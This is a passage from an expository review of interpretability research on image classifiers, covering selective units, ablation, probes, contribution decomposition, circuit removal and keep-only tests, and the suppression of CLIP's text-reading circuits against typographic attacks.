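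A later paper, *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), also chooses units by their response, picking out those selective for faces, as neuroscientists do with brain regions. It reports that these units are necessary for face perception, based on an experiment that suppressed the top 10% of them. When the researchers instead pushed 15% of the face-selective units towards their "face" response, the model reported a face in nearly every image. Later parts of the model evidently use activity in these units as evidence of a face.

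*Linking in Style* (2024) tested all 2,048 units in a late layer of ResNet-50 one by one. Its method changes a unit's activation, generates an image to match the new activations and runs the classifier on that image. For several units, this changed a class's probability by more than 0.15 on average. Most of these units affected a single class, and a few affected several. Some units controlled recognisable properties such as colour or snout length, and changing one unit could change the predicted class. This method is less direct than ablation, since the generated image might differ from the original in other ways.

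### Can a network do without selective units?

Removing a unit from a finished network has a built-in limitation, because the other units developed alongside it. The experiment can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. It can also miss a property that matters if several units share it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

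loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selective units, and a positive α rewards them. The team trained 20 networks for each setting and excluded the output layer from the calculation, because its units must be selective for classes.

For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the results were:

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
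|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no clear difference from ordinary training |

The network was slightly more accurate with less selectivity, and about as accurate with a third of the usual amount. Accuracy began to drop only when average selectivity fell to about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength the team tried, to about 25% at α = 5. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the team cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing about 2 percentage points.

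A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity into combinations of units. Suppose unit C outputs 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, while unit D outputs 1 for cats and 2 for dogs. Each unit has a selectivity of only 0.33, but the combination max(0, C − D) is perfectly selective, because it is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. In general, this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not merely moved their selectivity into combinations.

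In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed much the same whatever the penalty, so combinations of units there could still separate the classes about as sharply as before. The experiment is therefore least conclusive about the layers where Bau and colleagues found the most detectors for whole objects.

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This seems right about what networks must learn, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective units. Training with a penalty on class selectivity produces a different network, which may solve the problem differently. That network could also keep the penalty low and still have excellent detectors for fur or wheels, provided many classes share those features.

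#### Selectivity early in training

If networks can do without selective units, why do they learn them? *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it learned to classify ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training photographs. Over the next few passes it fell in the first three of the network's four main modules, though not to zero, and stayed high in the last.

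Ranadive and colleagues removed units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the earlier modules, this did more damage in the first few training passes than later, although the pattern was weak in one module. Penalising selectivity from the start also made the final network less accurate, whereas introducing the penalty after five passes made little difference. The researchers therefore describe the selective units in the earlier modules of a finished network as vestiges of the start of training. They suspect that the network uses these units as a crude shortcut to the answer early in training, when it behaves almost like a single weighted sum.

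In the last module, removing the most selective units did more damage throughout training than removing random ones, while in the earlier modules random removal always did more damage. Morcos and colleagues had found no such relationship in the later layers of the same kind of network. One possible reason is that they removed units one at a time, which can miss a unit's importance when other units can compensate for its loss, whereas Ranadive and colleagues removed increasing numbers of units.

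### When a class is easy to read but the network does not use it

In the two-unit example, a researcher could train a new classifier on unit B alone, and it would recognise dogs perfectly. Such a classifier is called a linear probe. It learns the weighted sum of activations that best predicts the class. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the class, but the network's own weights may be quite different from the probe's.

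Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probes with ablation in four networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For a given class, they measured each unit's average activation on all images and its selectivity, here the difference between its average activation on the class and on other classes. They split the units of each layer into four equal groups by selectivity, then split each of those into four by average activation on all images, which gave 16 equal groups.

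The team trained a probe on each group and, separately, set the whole group to zero. They measured the damage by how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of its 1,000 answers. If the correct class is "bookcase" and it falls from 1st to 61st, the damage is 60 ranks.

The probes did best on groups of units that were either much more or much less active on the class than on others. Removing many of these groups did little or no harm. Removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active did the most damage. This held on average in all four networks and was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, some other groups also mattered.

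Simple arithmetic suggests why activation size matters. A unit might output 0.01 on dogs and 0 on everything else. A probe can give it a weight of 100 and recognise every dog. If the network gives it a weight of 2, the unit adds only 0.02 to the dog score, so removing it would have no noticeable effect.

Ablation can also fail to show whether the network uses a unit that is *less* active on a class. A unit that outputs 0 on dogs and 1 on everything else is as informative to a probe as a dog detector. But on a dog photograph it is already at 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing. Any harm would appear on photographs of other things, which the damage score for dogs leaves out.

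The damage also varied between classes and layers. For bookcases, removing the most selective and active group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places. For the junco, a small bird, removing a group from any layer lowered it by no more than 60 places, and the group whose removal did the most damage was in the second-to-last layer. The averages for the other three networks are less reliable than AlexNet's because they were tested on only eight classes, while AlexNet was tested on 50. Hayne and colleagues also point out that they chose the size of the grid by hand and that groups contain different numbers of units in different layers, which makes layers hard to compare.

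Being able to read an answer from part of a network doesn't always mean that the prediction depends on that part. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects. These networks keep a list of numbers for each patch of the image and one extra list that summarises the whole. Huang and Chang swapped individual lists between pairs of images to see which affected the count. In the middle layers, the lists for patches with objects had a strong effect, although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count well from the same patches, but swapping their lists had no effect because the count now depended on the summary list. Choosing units or patches by how well they reveal the count would therefore have led to the final layer instead of the middle ones.

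*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus. Removing the single directions that best predicted motion or colour lowered accuracy by less than 0.5% in all ten networks. The researchers also chose larger sets of directions because they were enough for the task, and these sets did include what the networks relied on.

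#### Two models of a face area

Two methods can agree about what a layer represents but disagree about which of its units matter. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle show this in *Representation with a capital 'R'* with the fusiform face area, a part of the human brain that responds strongly to faces. They built two models that predict its average response to a photograph. Both models use a weighted sum of activations from fc6, a late layer of AlexNet, but the method for choosing the weights differs.

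One model uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the other uses a form of lasso regression, which penalises the sum of their absolute values and here allows no negative weights. Suppose units A and B both output 1 on dogs and 0 elsewhere, and each model has to predict 2 on dogs and 0 elsewhere. The formulas A + B, 2A and 2B all give the right answer. Ridge regression selects A + B, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². The lasso penalty is the same for all three, but with real data lasso tends to give weight to only a few units.

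The lasso and ridge models predicted the brain's responses about equally well on 1,000 photographs that neither had seen. For each model, the researchers then removed the 1% of AlexNet's fc6 units with the largest weights and measured how much accuracy each ImageNet class lost. The two sets of losses had a correlation of only 0.149, so either set accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Removing the lasso model's units lowered accuracy on classes such as trombone and balance beam, whose photographs often include faces, while removing the ridge model's units lowered it on container ships and poles.

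This demonstration is small, covering one region of one person's brain and one layer of one network. Both models' weights were also fitted to the brain, so they did not have to match the ones AlexNet uses to name objects. But research of this kind often fits weights this way, and the demonstration shows how little a good prediction tells us about which units help to recognise objects. Prince and colleagues suggest testing such models by removing units as well as by comparing their predictions.

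### Measuring contributions instead of activations

In the two-unit example, the formula shows without an experiment that B does not affect the score. On a dog photograph, A contributes 1 × 2 = 2 to the score and B contributes 1 × 0 = 0. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* extends this idea to the hidden layers of large networks. Its method, CODEC, estimates how much each unit contributes to the output and then looks for groups of units that contribute together.

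#### Estimating a contribution

A hidden unit in a deep network affects the class score through many later layers, so there is no single weight to look up. CODEC instead uses integrated gradients, which follow the gradient from a baseline image to the photograph, much as the path method of Liu and colleagues does. The contribution of unit j is approximately

C_j ≈ Σ_k (∂y/∂h_j at step k) · (h_j at step k − h_j at step k−1)

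Here h_j is the unit's activation and y is the logit of the network's top-ranked class. At each small step k from the baseline to the photograph, the formula multiplies the change in h_j by the rate at which y changes with h_j.

A method that takes less computation, like Cross-Layer Attribution, multiplies the final activation by the final gradient. This can give the wrong answer. In an invented example, y = max(0, h − 0.55) and h rises from 0 to 1, so y rises by 0.45. The method gives 1 × 1 = 1, more than twice the true change, because it applies the final gradient of 1 to the whole rise in h. Integrated gradients with ten steps count only the last five, where h is above 0.55, and give 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The researchers used ten steps in their experiments.

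They applied the method to ResNet-50 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, summing each unit's contributions over all positions in the image. In every block they analysed, contributions were concentrated in fewer units than activations were. Many units that are active on a photograph therefore contribute little to the network's answer. Some highly active units even lower the score, which cannot be determined from their activations alone.

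#### Grouping the contributions

The next step is a sparse autoencoder, which earlier work mostly trained on activations. Here it receives the list c of positive contributions for a photograph and approximates it as

c ≈ Σ_i z_i · m_i

Each m_i is a mode, a fixed pattern of contributions across units, and z_i is the strength of that mode on the photograph. Strengths below a threshold become zero, so only some modes are active at once. The main experiments used three times as many modes as units. On average, the reconstructions accounted for about 85% of the variation in the contributions.

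The choice of input affects how an autoencoder would group units A and B. An autoencoder trained on their activations would put them in the same group, because they are always active together. One trained on their contributions would receive 2 for A and 0 for B, so its dog group would contain only A.

Training uses no class labels. The mode for a class is the one whose strength correlates best with membership of that class across the 50,000 photographs. In the intermediate blocks, modes from contributions matched ImageNet classes better than modes from activations did.

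Researchers can trace a mode back to the pixels that contribute through it. In the seventh layer they analysed, two modes associated with violins picked out parts such as shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes. A mode that matches a class may therefore detect a component that the class shares with others.

#### Removing the groups and keeping only the groups

The researchers then tested the modes in two ways. In the ablation test, they set the units with the largest weights in a mode to zero. In the keep-only test, they kept those units and set all the others in the block to zero. In both tests, they compared accuracy on the chosen class with accuracy on another class picked at random.

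For the black widow spider, they took units from the two best-matching modes. Removing 2% of the units in a block (about 20 of 1,024) greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected units produced a network that could accurately classify black widows but no other class.

The team repeated the tests across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Groups based on contributions needed fewer units to eliminate a class than groups based on activations, and they also did better in the keep-only test. Ablation became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks, which may be where the network starts to organise information by class.

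The method also works for categories without their own label. The researchers combined all the modes whose strength correlated above 0.2 with the presence of any breed of dog. When they removed the corresponding units from a late block, the network could no longer classify dogs, but other classes were little affected. Keeping only those units preserved the network's ability to classify dogs but reduced its accuracy on everything else to nearly zero.

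These are better tests of use than any correlation. But each test concerns only one block and leaves the layers before and after it intact, so the selected units are enough only in combination with the rest of the network. The researchers also derived and tested the modes on the same validation photographs, which may have made the results look somewhat better than they would on new ones. The comparison with activations is less affected, since both kinds of group had this advantage. Comparing the modes with a simpler list, such as the units with the highest average contribution to each class, would help show how much the autoencoder adds.

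In a vision transformer, the contribution groups again did better than the activation groups, though ablation was less effective than in ResNet-50. In the second half of the network, removing the activation group that best matched a class often hurt other classes more than that class. The researchers suggest that some of these features carry information about a class but lower the network's output for it. Someone looking only at activations would have mistaken them for evidence in favour of the class.

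#### Why contributions still need checking

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* calls a unit's contribution "a direct causal measure". The gradients do come from the network's own computation, but an attribution is an estimate of what a unit does, and only ablation can check what happens without it. More steps would not remove the difference. Compare the earlier example, min(1, a + b), with a plain weighted sum, again with a = 1 and b = 1:

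| Output | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Output without a | Output without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5a + 0.5b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| min(1, a + b) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks output 1, and integrated gradients give the same contributions in each. But removing *a* halves the output of one network and has no effect on the other.

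## What happens to predictions when a circuit is removed?

Most of the removal experiments described so far removed units from one layer at a time. A circuit is harder to remove without affecting the rest of the network, because it spans several layers and its units usually also send signals to units outside it. Zeroing a wheel unit weakens the car unit, but it may also weaken a tractor unit that belongs to another circuit. In work first presented in 2023, Rajaram and colleagues avoided this side effect by restoring the units outside the circuit to their original values.

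### Cutting the links or silencing the circuit

Rajaram and colleagues use two procedures. Edge pruning cuts the links between the circuit's first two layers:

1. Run the network on a photograph as usual and save the activations of both layers.
2. Run it again, but set the circuit's units in the first layer to zero.
3. Compute the second layer from this altered first layer.
4. In the second layer, overwrite every unit outside the circuit with its saved activation.
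5. Let the network continue from there to its class scores.

In every layer that a circuit passes through, circuit pruning sets the circuit's units to zero and overwrites all other units with their saved activations.

A toy network shows the difference. Units A and C are in the first layer, and B and D are in the second. The circuit consists of A and B. Let

B = 2A + C
D = A + C
score = B + D

with A = 1 and C = 1 on some photograph.

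| Procedure | A | B | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Zero A and restore nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cut the link from A to B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Silence the circuit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Zeroing A lowers the score by 3, but 1 of those points is lost through D, which is outside the circuit. Cutting only the link from A to B leaves D unaffected, so the score falls by 2, the loss that comes through B.

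Neither procedure tests every member of a circuit. In edge pruning, the network runs normally after step 4, so the choice of units in the circuit's third layer doesn't affect the result. Circuit pruning overwrites every unit in every layer, so only its changes to the last of those layers can affect the class scores. In the toy network, the score would be 2 whether or not the procedure had zeroed A. In a network like InceptionV1, where each module takes input only from the one before, zeroing only the circuit's last-layer units would give the same result as zeroing the whole circuit.

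### CatFish

The effect of removing a circuit is easier to judge when the experimenter knows what the network should lose. The CatFish dataset makes this possible because each of its labels names a pair of objects. The ten objects are tabby cat, tench (a fish), sports car, hotpot, shopping cart, Petri dish, pyjamas, loafer, joystick and guillotine. Rajaram and colleagues used 20 of the 45 possible pairs as classes.

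The team made each picture from two photographs, one of each object, which they shrank to 100 by 100 pixels and placed without overlap on a plain background of 300 by 300 pixels. They made 3,000 training pictures per class, or 60,000 in all. The validation and test pictures came from different photographs. They used the training pictures to retrain an InceptionV1 that had already learned the ImageNet classes.

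The team traced each object's circuit in the network's last three layers, using 25 pictures that showed the object twice, such as two tabbies. This kept any other kind of object from influencing the choice of units. For comparison, they picked the same number of units per layer at random, by highest activation on the pictures, and by largest weights.

They removed each group by edge pruning and measured accuracy separately on classes that include the object and classes that do not. For tabby, four classes include the object and sixteen do not. Rajaram and colleagues found that:

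- Removing random units or the units with the largest weights made almost no difference.
- Removing the most active units clearly lowered accuracy on the classes with the object.
- Removing the traced circuit lowered it much more.
- On the classes without the object, accuracy rose slightly after the team removed either the traced circuit or the most active units.

The rise makes sense, because a network that no longer detects tabbies will stop mistaking other pictures for tabby pairs. It also makes general damage an unlikely explanation for the losses, since that would have hurt both groups of classes. As the team removed larger tabby circuits, the probability of the correct tabby class gradually fell.

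#### What does the network predict instead?

Removing the sports car circuit left the network able to recognize the loafer but not the car in a picture containing both. It was about equally likely to give the picture any of the labels that include a loafer.

A network would behave this way if it scored each class by adding up separate evidence for its two objects. Suppose each object in the picture adds 5 to the logit of every class that includes it. "Sports car and loafer" then has a logit of 10, the four other loafer classes and the three other sports car classes have 5 each, and the remaining twelve classes have 0. Softmax gives the correct class a probability of about 95%. Without the evidence for the car, all five loafer classes have a logit of 5 and a probability of just under 20% each.

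Accuracy would therefore not fall to zero even if the removal erased an object completely. If the network could no longer detect the tabby in a picture of a tabby and a Petri dish, guessing between the two classes that include a Petri dish would still give the right label half the time. Averaged over the four tabby classes, guessing this way would give an accuracy of about 29%.

#### Do the pairs reuse the object circuits?

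Each pair's circuit overlapped heavily with the circuits of its two objects, but this was weak evidence on its own. The team measured the overlap by comparing a pair circuit of 2k units per layer with the combined units of two object circuits of k units each. The circuits for "tabby and pyjamas" and "tabby and joystick" shared five units across three layers, and the photographs that most strongly activate those five show tabbies.

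The team found the tabby circuit using pictures that contained no pyjamas, yet removing it impaired the network's recognition of "tabby and pyjamas". The network must therefore use some of the same units for the pair as for the tabby alone. It is still unclear how the network combines these units with the pyjama units, because the team did not trace or cut the links where the two object circuits meet.

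### The car circuit in an ordinary network

The main objection to CatFish is that its training produced the structure the experiment found. Each label is a pair of objects, the two objects never overlap, and the network could already recognise all ten objects before training on pairs began, so the obvious way to do the task is to detect each object and combine the results. An ordinary ImageNet network has no labels for wheels or windows, so its training does not force it to detect sports cars by combining parts in the same way.

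Rajaram and colleagues partly answer this in an appendix, where they test the car circuit that Cross-Layer Attribution found in an ordinary InceptionV1. They replaced the signals along every path in the circuit with signals from a randomly chosen photograph of bananas, and measured how far the network's probabilities for pictures of sports cars moved. Their measure was the KL divergence:

KL = Σ_k p_k · log(p_k / q_k)

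Here p_k is the probability of class k before the change, q_k is its probability afterwards, and the result is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. Patching the traced circuit changed the probabilities more than patching random units, units with the largest weights, or units chosen by their estimated contribution to the car classes.

So the predictions of an ordinary network also depend on a traced circuit, and they depend on it more than on groups chosen in simpler ways. But KL divergence does not show which class gained probability. If "sports car" falls from 90% to 50% and one other class rises from 10% to 50%, the divergence is about 0.37 whether that class is "convertible" or "banana". Only the change to "banana" would mean that the network no longer recognised a car. The test also used only sports cars, so it does not show whether the same patch would disturb the recognition of dogs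 or teapots. CatFish is more informative on both points.

The largest-weight groups did badly in both tests, but this is weak evidence against the hand-traced circuits of 2020. Choosing units by weight alone is much cruder than hand tracing, which starts from a unit already known to detect cars, because large weights aren't specific to cars or tabbies. The traced car circuit also contains all four units of the hand-traced circuit, so patching the traced circuit disrupted both.

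### Removing the circuits for one photograph

In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon and colleagues randomly chose 100 ImageNet photographs, set all the units in each photograph's circuits to zero, and recorded the average logit across the photographs. They repeated this with the same number of random units, and again with the same number of units from outside the circuits.

| Network | Intact | Without the circuits | Without random units | Without units outside the circuits |
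|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

(The averages in the article's text do not all match these rows. It gives a drop of 8.67 for the ResNets, for example, while the two ResNet rows average 11.0.)

In ResNet-50, removing the circuits lowered the logit by 10.76, about seven times as much as removing random units. In MobileNetV3, the drop was less than twice the drop from removing random units. Removing units outside the circuits lowered the logit least in every network, probably because a random selection usually includes a few circuit units.

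A lower logit doesn't necessarily change the prediction. If the logits of all 1,000 classes fell by 10, the probabilities would stay exactly the same. For transformers, Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy instead, because these networks rescale their activations in a way that can hide changes in the logits:

| Network | Intact | Without the circuits | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.6% | 58.5% | 77.2% |
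| Swin-T | 81.9% | 36.9% | 81.3% |
| CLIP-ViT | 62.2% | 23.8% | 59.8% |

The predictions depend on the circuits to different degrees. The ViT still named more than half of the photographs correctly without them, so the circuits were unnecessary for many photographs.

When Kwon and colleagues loosened the threshold for ResNet-50 to allow more units into the circuit, removing the circuit lowered the logit by roughly the same amount. They suggest that any one photograph engages only a small part of the network and that the rest is redundant.

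*Granular Concept Circuits* also compares its algorithm with Cross-Layer Attribution by deleting links in the last block of ResNet-50, strongest first. Performance fell slightly faster when Cross-Layer Attribution ranked the links. This fits the design of the *Granular Concept Circuits* algorithm, which discards some influential links because the units they join seem unrelated.

Removing a circuit can also correct a mistake. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues found circuits related to both in the last block. Zeroing the soccer-ball circuit raised the logit for "schipperke", and so did doubling the activations in the dog circuit. This is a single example, but the logit changed in the direction expected from the circuits' labels.

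### Are random units a fair comparison?

The circuits in *Granular Concept Circuits* start from units that are unusually active on a given photograph. Many randomly chosen units will output zero on the same photograph, so removing them changes nothing. If removing a circuit affects the prediction more than removing random units, this could therefore be because the algorithm found the right units or because it removed more activity.

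Suppose all ten units in a circuit have an activation of 5, while only two of ten random units are active, also at 5. Removing the circuit takes away a total activation of 50, and removing the random units takes away 10. If each point of activation in any unit added 0.1 to the logit, removing the circuit would lower the logit by 5, and removing the random units would lower it by 1. The circuit would look five times as important only because more of its units were active.

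Recent papers on language models use stricter comparisons:

- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) matches its random units to the circuit layer by layer. One of its experiments also removes units that are highly active but have a low estimated effect.
- *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds features in random order until their combined contribution is about as large as that of the features under test. Both removals then take away roughly the same amount.
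- *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) leaves out units that are large for unrelated reasons, because "ablation rewards size". It also uses many random groups, since a few of them happen to include units that the model relies on heavily. At the end of training, only 8 of its 16 chosen groups did more damage than every one of 320 random groups.

CatFish compared removing the traced circuits with removing the most active units. Removing the most active units noticeably damaged predictions, so activity explains part of the effect, but removing the circuits did much more damage. *Granular Concept Circuits* has no such comparison. Its sevenfold difference in ResNet-50 is good evidence that the circuits contain units the network needs, but weaker evidence that the algorithm finds those units better than simply choosing the most active ones would.

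### Stopping CLIP from reading

In the experiments so far, removing a circuit mostly made the network worse at something, which can happen for many reasons, including general damage. General damage is a less plausible explanation when removing a circuit improves the network in a way the researchers predicted.

CLIP is a model trained on photographs and their captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing the image with a written description of each class and picking the closest match. It also learns to read words in pictures, which makes it easy to fool. If someone tapes a note with the word "iPod" on it to an apple, CLIP may label the apple an iPod. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

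Rajaram and colleagues tested whether CLIP could tell if real traffic lights were red or green when text in the picture named the wrong colour. Its accuracy was 3%. To find the circuit that reads the words "red traffic light" and "green traffic light", they added those words to unrelated ImageNet photographs in random sizes, colours and positions, and applied Cross-Layer Attribution. Silencing this circuit raised accuracy to 87%, although it removed only 6% of the connections in one of CLIP's layers.

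With two possible answers, a model that had lost all the relevant information would score about 50%. CLIP's score of 3% before the removal means that it followed the text almost every time. Random damage might have moved the score towards 50%, but the score of 87% after the removal means that CLIP could still recognise the lamp's colour and now used this information, which the text circuit had been overriding. However, the team tried three layers and many circuit sizes, so the reported result may overstate how well the method works, and telling red from green is a very narrow task.

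Later work found similar effects on much broader tasks. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied five CLIP models built as vision transformers. Components called attention heads carry information from the patches of an image to the list of numbers that summarises it. The team ranked the heads by how much they attended to patches with text. They then went down the ranking and switched off each head's contribution to the summary if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point.

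The resulting circuits contained at most about a tenth of the heads. On photographs with real misleading notes, accuracy rose by between 9 and 31 points, depending on the model and the dataset, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures changed by less than 1 point. The written word became a less likely answer when the team made the heads attend less to the patches, and a more likely one when the team made them attend more.

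To stop CLIP from labelling pictures with the words written on them, Żukowska and colleagues removed the contribution of a circuit's connections rather than whole heads. For each part of the circuit, they measured how its activations changed when text appeared and subtracted that change. With large text, the share of pictures that CLIP labelled with the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Suppressing random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. The defence lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures only from 57.0% to 55.8% for large text, but from 57.1% to 49.9% for text that formed a frame around the picture.

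Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found the text heads without using class labels. They trained a small network to split each head's output into learned features, and tried two ways of spotting features that respond to text. One looks for features whose top photographs have little in common visually, as happens when only the presence of writing connects them. The other measures how much of a feature's activation comes from patches with text. They then redirected the selected heads' attention away from the patches. The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models:

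| Heads suppressed | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet pictures with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Chosen by Hufe and colleagues' method | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Chosen by dissimilar photographs | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Chosen by text patches | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

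The last four columns show results for collections of pictures with misleading text. Three methods of choosing heads all produced large gains on every collection, so the effect is unlikely to depend on a quirk of one method. The team also tried suppressing a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text. With heads chosen by dissimilar photographs, this brought accuracy on ordinary pictures back to 81.4%, but lowered it on the Disentangling collection from 82.4% to 76.8%.

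CLIP's reading circuit is the clearest case in which researchers identified a group of units by what it does, removed it, and got the result they expected. Reading is also unusually easy to separate from other abilities, because misleading text and the object it sits on are different things in different parts of the picture, whereas a car's wheels and windows both count towards the same answer.

### Predicting the effect of many removals at once

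Removing one group of units tests only that group. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) looked for a formula that predicts a network's output for a given photograph when any combination of the network's parts is removed. They call this component attribution.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the parts were its 22,720 convolutional filters. The researchers switched off a random 5% of the filters (1,136 of them) and recorded the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. A positive margin means that the network's answer is right. After 100,000 such trials for each photograph, they fitted the formula

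margin ≈ b + Σ_i w_i · s_i

Here s_i is 1 if filter i is on and 0 if it is off, b is a constant, and w_i is the estimated contribution of filter i. The formula assumes that contributions are additive.

The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual margins on new random combinations. The comparison method switches off one filter at a time and adds up the separate effects.

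| Share of filters switched off | Fitted on joint removals | Added up from single removals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| 7.5% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 0.10 |

At 5%, the fitted formula accounts for about 42% of the variation in the margin (0.65²), and the single removals account for about 12%. So a filter's effect depends a good deal on which other filters are missing, and removing filters one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing a group. But a plain sum captures a substantial part of the joint effect when the researchers fit it to joint removals. Some of the remaining variation presumably comes from interactions between filters that a sum can't express, and some from the limited number of trials.

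Backups explain why the fitted formula does better and why it gets worse as more filters go missing. In the earlier example, min(1, a + b), either input is enough, so single removals give each a contribution of 0. If random trials switch off 5% of the parts, b is missing in about 5% of the trials where a is missing, and in those trials the output falls from 1 to 0. The fitted contribution of each is therefore about 0.05. The formula predicts that losing both will lower the output by 0.1, but the output actually falls by 1. Switching off 10% of the parts would give fitted contributions of about 0.1, so contributions fitted at one level of damage are too small at a higher one.

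Despite these errors, the estimates were good enough to find small groups with large effects. To stop the network from recognizing the class "chain-link fence", the researchers looked for filters that contributed much more on photographs of fences than on others. Switching off just eight filters lowered accuracy on the class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. On a separate set of sketches, accuracy on fences fell from 54.9% to 27.5%, while the average over all classes stayed at 24.5%. The same method reduced CLIP's dependence on text. Switching off 300 of its 82,944 parts raised accuracy on photographs with real misleading notes from 54% to 86%.

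The network depends on the eight fence filters as a group, but nobody has shown that they form a circuit. The researchers chose them for their effect on the margin and did not check what the filters respond to or whether they influence one another. CatFish tested a connected group, but in a network trained on pairs.

After the removal, the ResNet-50 still recognised one fence in five, perhaps because other filters can partly compensate for the missing ones. Vision transformers may also have this kind of redundancy. Żukowska and colleagues found that the circuits for a single class differed from run to run, and they interpret this as a sign that several partly overlapping circuits can produce the same behaviour. If they are right, a network could keep recognising an object after losing a circuit that it normally uses.

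## Can a circuit recognise its object alone?

Switching off eight filters made a ResNet-50 miss most chain-link fences, but those filters may not be able to recognise a fence by themselves. To test this, researchers use a keep-only test, in which they silence everything outside the circuit, usually by setting it to zero, and count how often the network still gives the right class. Earlier versions were narrower. Hamblin and colleagues kept only the weights that a single unit needed, and the keep-only test in CODEC silenced the rest of one block at a time. Anani and colleagues silence units at four depths of a network at once and report circuits that recognise their class far better than the whole network does.

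### Enough but not needed

Suppose a network answers "car" when its window and wheel units are both active, or when its number-plate unit is active. A photograph shows all three features:

| Units left on | Does the network answer "car"? |
|---|---|
| All three | Yes |
| Number plate only | Yes |
| Windows and wheels only | Yes |
| Windows only | No |
| Wheels only | No |

The number-plate unit passes the keep-only test, so it is sufficient for the answer. But it isn't necessary, because windows and wheels together produce the same answer without it. In a network with no number-plate unit, the wheel unit would be necessary, since windows alone are not enough. The wheel unit would still fail the keep-only test.

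### Circuits that change with the photographs

Żukowska and colleagues tested how much a circuit depends on its example photographs by finding 20 circuits per class in vision transformers, each from a different sample of 128 photographs. Only about a third of the connections appeared in at least 90% of the circuits for their class. The circuits became steadily more alike as the samples grew from 8 photographs to 128, so part of the variation comes from having too few examples.

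Anani and colleagues try to remove the parts of a circuit that depend on a few particular photographs. Their method, Certified Circuits, works with any discovery algorithm. In the main experiments, it goes like this:

1. Take 50 photographs of one ImageNet class.
2. Delete each photograph with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20.
3. Run the discovery algorithm on the photographs that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 1,000 circuits, and count how often each unit appears.
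5. Keep a unit only if the counts show, with high statistical confidence, that the algorithm would choose it in more than 95% of such runs.

The method tests 3,840 units at once, so it also corrects for the chance that a few pass by luck. With the correction, a unit has to appear in about 98% of the 1,000 runs. The extra runs add little time because the method computes the scores for each photograph only once. Finding a certified circuit took 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 for an ordinary one.

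As an invented example, suppose the discovery algorithm picks any unit that at least two of the remaining photographs excite strongly. If 20 of the 50 crocodile photographs show teeth, at least two of those remain in more than 99.9% of runs, so the unit for teeth is kept. If 5 of the photographs show a bird, at least two of those remain in only about 66% of runs, so a unit for birds is dropped. The real method did the same in one of the paper's examples, keeping units for teeth and dropping units for birds.

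A majority vote would have kept the bird unit, since 66% is more than half. When Anani and colleagues tried majority voting with the same 1,000 runs, it gave better circuits than running the algorithm once, but clearly worse ones than the 95% threshold. The strict threshold therefore matters as well as the averaging.

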